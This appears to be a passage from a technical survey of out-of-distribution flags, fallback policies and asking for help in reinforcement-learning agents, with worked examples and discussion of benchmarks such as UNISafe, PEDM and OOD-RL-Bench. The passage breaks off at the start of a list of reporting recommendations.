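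- **Policy disagreement.** Five agents train from different starting weights. The score measures how far their action probabilities are from the group's average.
- **Value disagreement.** Five networks estimate the future reward of the same agent. The score measures how far their estimates are from the average.

For both disagreement scores, the system ignores the two most extreme of the five outputs. It hands over control when the variance of the score across the last five steps stays above a threshold for a set number of steps. As described, this rule detects only disagreement that fluctuates. Constant disagreement would not trigger it, however high, because five identical scores have zero variance.

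Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three triggers gave the same video quality under familiar network conditions. That quality was better than with Buffer-Based alone but worse than with Pensieve alone, so flagging lowered quality even when nothing was wrong.

Pensieve was trained on one of six sets of network conditions and tested on another, which gave 30 mismatched pairs. Two of the sets came from real mobile networks in Norway and Belgium. Pensieve beat Buffer-Based whenever training and test conditions matched, but it usually did worse when they differed, and sometimes did worse than choosing resolutions at random.

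All three triggers improved on unprotected Pensieve in the worst, average and median case. Novelty had the best worst-case and average results. Value disagreement had a similar median and the best single results, probably because it sometimes left Pensieve in control when conditions were new but the value networks agreed. Policy disagreement did worst of the three, with an average below that of random choice.

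Rotman and colleagues suggest that separately trained agents can learn different policies that are all good, so they disagree even in familiar conditions. The calibrated threshold therefore had to be lenient, and it missed unfamiliar conditions. The value networks avoid this problem because they all evaluate the same agent. Novelty detection took eight seconds to train, compared with about four hours for each value network and eight hours for each agent.

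The novelty trigger would probably perform worse with a poor fallback. Buffer-Based did better than Pensieve in most unfamiliar conditions, so flagging harmless novelty reduced performance only slightly.

### When control returns

Rotman and colleagues do not describe a rule for returning control to Pensieve. The simplest rule is to check again at every step and return control as soon as the learned policy's proposed action passes. Seo and colleagues do this in UNISafe.

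If the score stays close to the threshold, this rule can make control switch back and forth between the learned policy and the fallback. This can be dangerous even if each controller is sensible on its own. For example, if the learned policy steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, switching at every step could take a car straight into it.

A common remedy is hysteresis, in which the threshold for returning control is lower than the threshold for taking it away. Suppose the truck's scores on seven consecutive steps are 0.021, 0.019, 0.021, 0.018, 0.022, 0.016 and 0.014. With a single threshold of 0.02, control switches six times. If the fallback takes over at 0.02 and returns control only below 0.015, control switches twice, but the fallback drives for six steps instead of three. Similarly, in ThriftyDAgger the human supervisor keeps control until the estimated risk falls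 below its median.

Even with hysteresis, the agent can still get stuck in a slower loop, in which the fallback returns it to familiar states and the learned policy heads for the same boundary again. The agent stays safe but never finishes its task. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) address this problem in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* for fallbacks that provably reach a goal and stay there. At each step, their wrapper uses the learned policy's value estimate and a random draw to choose between the two policies. They prove that, under their assumptions, the combined system also reaches the goal. The wrapper does not detect or prevent safety violations, so it would need a separate flag for those.

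### Steering away before the boundary

An agent that checks only its next action may detect danger too late to avoid it. In most of the tasks used to test Recovery RL, the recovery policy was already in control when the violation happened. UNISafe addresses this problem by learning in advance which situations inevitably lead to failure.

Its world model compresses camera images into an internal state $z$ and predicts the next one. A classifier assigns each state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for a failure such as a fallen block. A separate ensemble of five or ten networks also predicts the next state, and the Jensen–Rényi divergence among their predictions is the uncertainty $u$. Seo and colleagues add $u$ to the state and define a new margin:

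$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a conformal threshold calibrated on whole runs, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier predicts a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon$, so UNISafe treats every sufficiently unfamiliar transition as a failure, even if it would be safe.

A value function then looks ahead. Without discounting, it satisfies

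$$V(z,u) = \min\Big\{\tilde\ell(z,u),\ \max_a V(z',u')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ and $u'$ follow from action $a$. $V$ is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it always takes the safest action. If $V$ is negative, the robot can no longer avoid a failure or an unfamiliar transition. The fallback policy takes the action that leads to the highest $V$.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.5, $\kappa$ is 2 and the classifier's margin is 1 everywhere. The current uncertainty is 0.2, so the margin is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If every action leads to an uncertainty of 0.9, the next margin is −0.8, so $V$ is at most −0.8 even though the current state is familiar. If one action leads to a place where the robot can keep the uncertainty at 0.3, the margin there is 0.4 and $V$ is 0.4. Enough later reward can outweigh an uncertainty penalty in MOPO, but not here, because $V$ is a minimum rather than a sum.

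UNISafe learns $V$ and the fallback policy entirely in the world model, using imagined runs of up to 20 or 30 steps that start from recorded situations. In use, it overrides a proposed action if the action's uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon$ or if the value of the predicted next state is too low. The value function does not depend on the source of the proposed action, so the same filter can work with different learned policies or a human operator.

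### The car test

Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car that moves at a constant speed and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. They knew the exact equations of motion, so they could compute which states were truly safe. The training data contained 1,000 safe runs and no examples of the forbidden region, so uncertainty was the only possible warning.

| Uncertainty score | Balanced accuracy | Runs that stayed safe |
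|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.94 | 97% |
| Variance of predicted means | 0.93 | 94% |
| Density of state and action | 0.92 | 77% |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.83 | 79% |
| Density of state alone | 0.77 | 64% |

Using the density of state and action as the score classified states almost as well as the best score did, but far fewer runs stayed safe. A filter can recognise most of the dangerous states and still learn a poor fallback policy.

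Accuracy also depended on the threshold, and in this test it fell much more when the threshold was too high than when it was too low. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the balanced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.71, because the filter then classed 57% of unsafe states as safe. Lowering the threshold by the same amount reduced the balanced accuracy to 0.90, with 15% of safe states classed as unsafe.

In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the data included some random runs in which the car could hit it. The table compares UNISafe with an otherwise similar filter that guards only against failures it has learned to recognise.

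| Random runs in the data | Balanced accuracy, known failures only | Balanced accuracy, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Using uncertainty helped most when the data contained few failures. With data from 50 random runs, UNISafe kept the car safe when it started from 82% of 181 difficult points, where it was heading for the obstacle, compared with 63% for the simpler filter. UNISafe had no overall advantage across about 10,000 starting points of all kinds, with 97% safe compared with 98% for the simpler filter.

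The obstacle test also used some outside knowledge. The area outside the map was safe but unfamiliar, so UNISafe would have discouraged the car from driving there to avoid the obstacle. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A designer could do this for a real robot only by knowing in advance which unfamiliar places were harmless.

### Blocks and Jenga

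Seo and colleagues also tried several uncertainty scores on the simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack. The table covers 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Timed out | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, Jensen–Rényi divergence | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of predicted means | 18% | 28% | 51% |
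| UNISafe, largest predicted variance | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe, density | 24% | 10% | 28% |

The variance of predicted means led to slightly fewer failures than the Jensen–Rényi divergence, but the difference is small enough to be chance. It also led to more timeouts, and that difference is too large to be chance. The arm completed the task safely in 54% of runs with the variance score, 58% without any filter, and 72% with the Jensen–Rényi divergence. Seo and colleagues attribute the excess caution to the variance score's sensitivity to noise.

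The filter also had to work with policies other than the one that produced its training data, including one trained to copy 200 safe demonstrations. UNISafe cut that policy's failure rate from 44% to 15%, but timeouts rose from 4% to 28%, so the success rate rose only from 52% to 57%. The filter for known failures raised the policy's failure rate to 51%. Seo and colleagues explain that such a filter overestimates the safety of unfamiliar actions, so its own fallback policy can choose them.

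Another approach penalises uncertainty during training instead of checking it in use. In tests of UNISafe, a policy trained offline with such a penalty failed in 63% of runs, and adding the UNISafe filter reduced this to 26%. When the size, weight and friction of the blocks varied, the filter reduced the same policy's failures from 95% to 36%. Results are reported for only one penalty weight, so a better-tuned penalty might have worked better.

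The hardware test used a real robot arm to play Jenga, in which the player pulls a block out of a tower and places it on top. The training data contained 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 random runs without contact. A human operator controlled the arm and could still tilt and pull blocks carefully, but UNISafe intervened when the movements were erratic.

Seo and colleagues replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe also intervened more, overriding 19% of steps compared with 8% for the other filter. These results are strong evidence that UNISafe can prevent collapses, but they do not measure how often the arm could finish the game, because the replayed commands did not adapt after an intervention. The tower also had the same layout throughout, and UNISafe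 could not reliably protect a tower with an entirely different layout.

### When the fallback is unsafe too

A learned fallback policy can be as unfamiliar with a situation as the policy it replaces. SEVI's recovery policy, for example, learned from recorded near-failures and may not know how to escape from other kinds. Seo and colleagues therefore propose checking the fallback's action as well:

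$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} \text{proposed action} & \text{if it passes the filter} \\ \text{fallback action} & \text{if the proposal fails and } u(\text{fallback}) \le \epsilon \\ \text{halt} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In examples from the Jenga task, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour, because the uncertainty stayed below the threshold. It halted when the camera images differed greatly from the training data.

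Halting is a reasonable last resort for a robot arm on a table but not for a truck on a highway. If no option is safe, the agent has to compare the risks, as in the cost rule, and continuing may be the best choice even when the flag is correct. Malaniya and colleagues describe an existing method, SAILR, that makes this comparison and replaces an action only if its estimated future cost is sufficiently higher than that of the backup policy's action. The comparison depends on the accuracy of both estimates, which are least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

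### Asking a mentor

An agent cannot learn by trial and error from a mistake that it cannot undo. If it must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, no algorithm can guarantee the right choice without more information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) provides that information through a mentor, who shows the agent what they would do in the current state.

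*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an earlier paper, deals only with avoiding catastrophes, meaning errors that nobody can repair. It defines $\mu_t(s,a)$ as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, and the chance of avoiding it over $T$ steps is the product of these numbers. The agent never observes $\mu_t$ and learns only from a mentor's answers. As $T$ grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe should approach the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help should approach zero.

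This is impossible without further assumptions about the mentor's policy. The proof divides the states into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Even if a wrong guess causes a catastrophe only once in 40,000 times on average, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is about 0.001%, while the mentor's is 100%.

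The positive result needs several assumptions:

- **Similar states call for similar actions.** If the agent uses the mentor's action from a state at distance $r$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $Lr$, where $L$ is a constant. A 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, for example, should usually call for the same response as a 3.1-millimetre spot.
- **The mentor's policy is learnable.** It belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples.
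- **The agent can measure familiarity.** It must be able to compute the distance from its current state to the nearest relevant earlier one.
- **The mentor answers in time.** The agent sees the answer before it acts.

The agent then follows this rule:

1. Use an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action.
2. Among the unfamiliar states where the agent has already asked for help, find the nearest one in which the mentor chose that same action.
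3. If the distance exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store it.
4. Otherwise, take the predicted action.

To train the predictor, the agent also asks on some randomly chosen steps. Its uncertainty score is a nearest-neighbour distance that takes the action into account.

If the predictor is expected to make at most $R$ mistakes, the guarantee follows from multiplying $R$ by the most that one mistake can cost:

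$$\text{added risk of catastrophe} \le L\,\epsilon\,R$$

With $L = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 50$, the added risk is at most 5%. A smaller $\epsilon$ lowers the risk but makes the agent ask more questions. The number of questions about unfamiliar states can grow as $1/\epsilon^n$, where $n$ is the number of state dimensions. Halving $\epsilon$ can therefore quadruple that number in two dimensions and multiply it by 1,024 in ten.

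In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues balance the two by choosing $\epsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. For one standard measure $d$ of the complexity of the mentor's class, and with $D$ as the greatest distance between any two states the agent meets, this gives

$$\text{added risk} = O\big(L\,d\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\log T\big), \qquad \text{questions} = O\big(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}(d+\mathbb{E}[D^n])\big)$$

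Both the added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrink roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With one dimension ($n = 1$) and a million steps ($T = 10^6$), this factor is 0.03. With ten dimensions it is 0.53, and reducing it to 0.03 would take $10^{33}$ steps. The truck's state includes the positions and speeds of up to 25 other vehicles, so the theorem would guarantee very little for it in practice unless a much simpler description of the state also satisfied the assumptions.

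The 2024 paper left open whether such an agent could also earn a high reward. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can, even with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an early disaster counts against the agent for the rest of the run. The average shortfall per step still approaches zero. But the agent learns to do about as well as the mentor, so it would be careless if the mentor were.

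### Consulting a language model

Human mentors are expensive and often too slow, so some researchers use a language model instead. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on FrozenLake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

At each step, Monteiro and colleagues ran the trained agent's network 100 times with dropout and added the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty of its action probabilities. If the sum exceeded a tuned threshold, they gave a language model the agent's position, the goal, the nearby squares and the agent's proposed action. The model could confirm or replace that action. They compared seven language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

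The language models did not clearly improve the agent's performance on new maps of the same size as those used in training. On 8-by-8 maps, the agent alone reached the goal in 79% of runs, and adding a language model never raised that rate. The agent consulted the smallest model on 59% of steps, but this changed only about 0.1% of its actions. A model with 3 billion parameters replaced more actions, and the success rate fell to 71%.

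Moving the agent from 8-by-8 maps to smaller ones changed the picture:

| Helper | 4-by-4 maps | 5-by-5 maps | 6-by-6 maps | 7-by-7 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 37% | 23% | 11% | 10% |
| 14 billion parameters | 7% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 95% | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| 72 billion parameters | 95% | 86% | 75% | 68% |

With help from the two largest models, the agent went from almost always failing to often succeeding. But it consulted its helper on every step of these tests, so always asking would have given the same result, and the tests don't show whether the flag can pick out the moments when help is needed. The score did correctly show that the smaller maps were unfamiliar as a whole.

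Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the combination succeeds where the agent and the language model each fail alone. But their tests of language models alone used maps of the original sizes, so they do not show how well the largest models would have done alone on the small maps.

### Whether the answer is worth having

An agent can be highly uncertain even when an answer would not help. In FrozenLake, an agent that finds two routes equally good splits its probability evenly between two actions. The entropy of that choice is 0.69, above some of the thresholds that Monteiro and colleagues used, so the agent would ask even though either route would work.

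Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, argue that an agent should ask only if the answer is likely to improve its decision by more than it costs. Suppose two networks, both equally plausible, estimate the value of staying in lane and of overtaking:

| Situation | Network 1: stay, overtake | Network 2: stay, overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar road | 10, 6 | 2, −2 |
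| Fairly familiar road | 5.0, 4.5 | 5.0, 5.7 |

On the unfamiliar road, the two networks' estimates differ by 8 points for each action, but both rate staying higher. If either network is right, advice about which action to take would not raise the expected value. On the familiar road, the estimates differ by at most 1.2 points, but the networks rank the actions differently. Overtaking has the higher average, 5.1. A perfect adviser would raise the expected value to 5.35, a gain of 0.25. If the agent always obeyed an adviser who is right 60% of the time, the expected value would rise only to 5.11. If asking reduces the reward by 0.1, the agent should ask the perfect adviser but not the other one.

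Shihab and colleagues train a model to predict the adviser's possible answers before the agent asks. From these predictions they calculate the expected gain $\hat\Delta$. The agent asks if

$$\hat\Delta - \beta \ge c$$

where $c$ is the cost of a question and $\beta$ allows for error in the estimate. A separate check decides whether to follow the answer.

The rule was tested on two tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, while the agent was still learning. The table shows results with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, averaged over 20 training runs of 60 episodes each.

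| When the agent asks | GoToObj: return | GoToObj: questions | GoToLocal: return | GoToLocal: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Every step | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertainty is high | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the predicted gain is high enough | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Asking at every step clearly lowered the return, because poor advice kept overriding a policy that was improving. On both tasks, asking when uncertain was also slightly worse than never asking. The new rule raised the return on GoToObj by 0.029, with a 95% margin of 0.016, but did not raise it on GoToLocal.

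Most of that gain seems to have come from asking rarely and early, not from choosing the right moments. Shihab and colleagues compared the new rule with other rules using the same number of questions. With the smaller language model, the new rule beat random timing on GoToObj by 0.019, but it had no clear advantage over asking all the questions early in training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it did not clearly beat even random timing. In a longer test, its advantage over never asking was no longer statistically significant after 500 episodes.

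The error allowance $\beta$ was hard to set. The version with a mathematical guarantee was about 2.14, so large that the agent never asked a question. The smaller version used in practice covered the true error in only 47% of the cases where the predicted gain was positive, short of the 90% target. The agent still asked about 90 questions on another task that it could already solve alone.

The check on answers accepted about 47% of deliberately corrupted answers and 65% of correct ones. When half of the answers were corrupted, switching the check off raised the average return on both tasks, by 0.022 and 0.026, because the check also blocked good advice.

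## Measuring how well flags work

Researchers test flags in very different ways. Seo and colleagues counted how many blocks fell with their filter switched on, while most tests of distance scores only measured whether faulty steps in a recording scored higher than normal ones. A flag can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### Four measures on one run

Suppose a truck's sensor develops a fault at step 6 of a ten-step run, and a detector gives these scores:

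| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Five faulty steps and five normal steps form 25 faulty-normal pairs. The faulty step scores higher in 22 of them, so the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 22/25 = 0.88. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still never raise an alarm in use if its threshold is too high.

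The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is based on precision, the share of flags that are correct. Lowering the threshold to each faulty step's score in turn gives precisions of 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/7. The AUPRC is their average, 0.90. Unlike AUROC, the AUPRC depends on how common faults are. If each normal step occurred 100 times, so that only 1% of steps were faulty, the AUROC would still be 0.88 but the AUPRC would fall to 0.61. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of faulty steps, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without that share.

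The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is measured at the highest threshold that still flags at least 95% of faulty steps. With five faulty steps, the detector has to flag all of them, which requires a threshold of 0.35. Two of the five normal steps reach that threshold, so the rate is 40%. Finding this threshold requires scores from faulty steps, so a designer who has only ordinary recordings cannot set it, and the deployed flag will have some other false-alarm rate.

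Detection delay depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.55, the first flag comes at step 8, a delay of two steps. Lowering the threshold to 0.42 shortens the delay to one step but causes a false alarm at step 4. Frequent false alarms can also produce a short delay. A detector that flagged a random 5% of steps would have an average delay of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 steps, even though it detects nothing.

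Testers usually count a run with no flag as having the longest possible delay, which makes the average delay ambiguous. If 334 steps remain after the fault, an average delay of 167 steps could come from a detector that always takes 167 steps or from one that flags half of the runs immediately and never flags the rest.

### Coverage, calibration error and outcomes

Some models output an interval or a probability instead of a bare score. Coverage is the fraction of true outcomes that fall inside the intervals, and Singh measured it for the walking-robot model. A model can reach any coverage by making its intervals wide enough, so coverage is informative only alongside the average interval width.

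Calibration error compares predicted probabilities with what happened. The tester sorts $n$ predictions into groups of similar probability and computes

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - f_b\big|$$

where group $b$ has $n_b$ predictions, $\bar p_b$ is their average and $f_b$ is the share of those runs that failed. Suppose a model predicts a 5% chance of failure for 80 runs, of which 8 fail, and a 50% chance for 20 runs, of which 10 fail. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04. The measure is nearly useless for rare failures. If one run in 1,000 fails, a model that always predicts zero has a calibration error of 0.001 and misses every failure.

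These numbers don't measure whether the flag made the agent safer. To find out, the tester has to switch on the response to the flag and count harmful events, completed tasks and overridden steps. All three counts are necessary because an agent can avoid harm by doing nothing, but then it completes no tasks. The counts depend on both the flag and the fallback, so the tester can't tell from a poor result which of the two was at fault.

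### Benchmarks from 2021 to 2024

Most benchmarks train an agent, change its environment and check whether the uncertainty scores rise. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of two balancing tasks, Cartpole and Pendulum, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They kept only the changes that made the trained agent fail. On Cartpole, an ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993 when the pole was four times its usual length. This figure is a poor guide to how well the ensemble detects a typical change, because they report each method's best result from up to 90 altered versions of Cartpole. On Pendulum, the ensemble's best result was 0.62.

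Danesh and Fern made the opposite choice in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, leaving out changes that made the agent fall or crash almost immediately. They wanted to test warnings that come before a disaster, and such failures are trivial to detect. Their benchmark has seven simulated tasks and eight kinds of fault. Averaged over four detectors, the AUROC ranged across tasks from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and from 0.77 to 0.83 for changed physics. The average detection delay was about 5 to 7 steps, but the detectors also flagged 9% to 18% of normal steps. Independent random alarms at those rates would take about 5 to 10 steps to flag a fault, so the short delays are weak evidence of detection.

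Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced the detector PEDM in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* and argued that sensor noise is too narrow a test. They instead made minor and severe changes to the environment's dynamics. They expect the detector to raise an alarm only for severe changes, because these harm the agent's performance and minor ones do not.

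Real faults often persist. A smudge on a camera lens causes a long series of similar errors, whereas most earlier tests used noise that was independent from step to step. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) therefore kept the strength of the noise constant and changed only its correlation over time. PEDM, which predicts one step at a time, had an average AUROC between 0.51 and 0.59 in three groups of tests, close to guessing. Their own detector, DEXTER, which summarises the last ten observations, had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 cases. In the simplest setting, with thresholds meant to cause false alarms in 1% of ordinary episodes, DEXTER took 20 to 28 steps to raise an alarm, while PEDM raised none within 200 steps.

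### OOD-RL-Bench

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine faults in the LunarLander task. It used one trained agent, which solves the task reliably and fires one of three engines or none at each step. Every detector learned from the same 30 ordinary runs. Each fault had 20 test runs of up to 500 steps and began at step 166, leaving at most 334 steps to detect it.

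The table gives averages over the nine faults. The last column comes from runs without any fault.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay (steps) | AUROC with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 | 0.68 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 | 0.64 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 | 0.67 |
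| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 | 0.46 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 | 0.66 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 | 0.81 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 | 0.64 |

Time-series features are statistics of recent observations, and Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly similar stretches of a run move apart. Ranking the detectors by AUPRC gave the same order, except that the last two swapped places.

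PEDM and ensemble disagreement both rely on several dynamics models, but only PEDM uses the next state, which partly explains why its AUROC is 0.15 higher. Ensemble disagreement doesn't need the next state, so it can be computed before the agent acts.

PEDM had the highest AUROC but was also the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in a held-out set of ordinary transitions, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. Faulty steps often scored higher than normal ones but stayed below that maximum for most of the run. When Mittag and colleagues later tested ACTI, they set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. That study used other tasks and mostly easier faults, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference in delay. The lower threshold also flagged about 5% of ordinary steps.

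### Which faults stayed hard

The next table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The first five faults are edits to recordings of ordinary runs. The last four occur during the flight, so they affect the agent's later actions.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
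| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Engine stuck on one command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movement scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Scaling that grows over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

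Delayed readings are old but plausible, and the movement from one to the next is physically possible. Only the recorded action doesn't match that movement, and a smoothly moving spacecraft changes little in a few steps.

Scaling that depends on the main engine is hard to detect partly because the benchmark labels every step after the onset as faulty, even though the physics changes only when that engine fires. Suppose the engine fires on 20% of those steps, and a detector recognises them perfectly but scores the rest like normal steps. Its AUROC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A detector could therefore score each step as well as that step allows and still have a low AUROC, although the fault's effects on the flight path should provide some further evidence. PEDM did not raise a timely alarm in any of the 20 runs.

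The growing fault has a similar problem, since its first steps are almost normal but count as faulty. PEDM also detected a stronger fault better, with an AUROC of 0.61 when movement was 15% larger than normal and 0.93 when it was 2.2 times normal. An average over faults therefore depends heavily on the strengths the tester chose.

A detector with a slightly lower AUROC can be far more useful if it responds sooner. When all movement was scaled up, time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899 and a detection delay of 27 steps, compared with 0.927 and 297 steps for PEDM.

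The density model does well on the stuck engine because the fault quickly carries the spacecraft into unusual states, which the model detects. This result doesn't mean that a density model can diagnose engines.

One agent in one task is a narrow basis for a ranking. In the later study, which used six tasks and ten trained agents for each, kernel density performed worse than both ensemble disagreement and the Mahalanobis distance. That study set fault strengths without using any detector's results, which removes one source of bias. It also excluded faults whose effects could not be controlled well. Delayed readings and action-dependent scaling, the two hardest faults, failed this check in four of the six tasks. The study's main averages exclude both, including PEDM's higher average of 0.917.

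### When time looks like a fault

Scores often drift during an ordinary run. A spacecraft high above the ground moves differently from one that has landed, and a detector may score the two phases differently even if nothing is wrong.

Danesh and Fern, Haider and colleagues, and Nasvytis and colleagues all compared steps after the onset with earlier steps of the same run. The tests of DEEDEE used the same comparison. Any upward drift in a detector's score during a run therefore counted in its favour. To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues took fault-free runs and labelled every step after step 166 as faulty. Lyapunov divergence had an AUROC of 0.81, and five other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68. Kernel density scored 0.38, so its drift would count against it.

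The solution is to compare each faulty run with a clean run from the same random seed, over the same time steps. Here is an invented example with a fault from step 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| Faulty run | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 2.15 |

Within the faulty run, every score after the onset is higher than every score before it, so the AUROC is 1. Compared with steps 4 to 6 of the clean run, the scores after the onset are higher in five of nine pairs, and the AUROC is 0.56, so the detector's scores mostly reflect how much time has passed in the run.

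On the real data, this matched-time comparison lowered the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 0.901 to 0.539 and that of PEDM from 0.935 to 0.874. All the AUROCs in the detector and fault tables above use it, except those in the column for runs without a fault. Mittag and colleagues also report a simpler correction, which subtracts the no-fault AUROC and adds 0.5. This can overcorrect, since a perfect detector with PEDM's no-fault AUROC of 0.68 would get 1 − 0.68 + 0.5 = 0.82 instead of 1.

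The choice of comparison can change the conclusion about a method. In a pilot test with one agent and within-run comparisons, adding the action to a detector seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With matched times and ten agents per task, Mittag and colleagues found a gain of 0.010.

Matching controls for the time step but not for the agent's situation. With a live fault, the faulty spacecraft may still be flying after its clean twin has landed, and the comparison includes that difference. Matching also needs a simulator that can repeat a run exactly. A deployed flag has no clean twin, but it can compare each score with the usual score at that time step, like the time-varying band in conformal calibration. In the later study, this shortened the delay by 16 steps compared with using one average for the whole run.

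### A changed environment is not the same as danger

Even a perfect result on these benchmarks would show only that a detector recognises changes. Suppose 50 of 100 runs have a fault, and that ten of the faulty runs and two of the others end in a crash. A flag that goes off in every faulty run and no others detects the change perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the labels record crashes instead of faults, the same flag misses two of the 12 crashes, 40 of its 50 alarms are false, and its AUROC falls to 0.69.

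Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Can you trust your Agent?*, arguing that a monitor should not intervene if the agent can still do its task. In their experiments, harmless changes were hard to distinguish from potentially unsafe ones, and standard evaluations could be misleading, depending on what the tester counted as unknown.

Earlier benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag minor changes. Nasvytis and colleagues reran ten kinds of minor change from the 2023 benchmark. DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76 on them and beat PEDM in nine of the ten, which they count as a success. By the 2023 paper's reasoning, a minor change does not affect the agent, so a detector need not raise an alarm, and PEDM's lower scores could be the better result. Which detector is better depends on whether the operator wants to know about harmless changes, perhaps as an early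 sign of wear, or wants to interrupt the agent only when necessary.

Testing whether flags predict harm requires labels for harm. In a simulator, the tester can save the state before an action, then repeatedly take the action from that state and let the agent continue without interruption. The label is the share of repeats that end in harm. With 100 repeats, the typical error for a true risk of 10% is 3 percentage points, so accurate labels for rare harms require many repeats.

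The tester should also restart from the flagged state with the fallback in control. If the fallback crashes as often as the agent, either the flag came too late or the crash was unavoidable, and neither case should count as a useful warning. The test set should include unfamiliar hazards, familiar hazards, and harmless but unfamiliar situations.

In runs with the response to flags switched on, a flag that prevents a crash looks like a false alarm. Running each seed twice, with the response off and on, avoids this and also shows any crashes the response causes. For example, crashes might fall from 12 to 5 in 100 pairs because the response prevented eight and caused one, which can't be seen from the totals alone.

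### What to report

A report on a flag should include:

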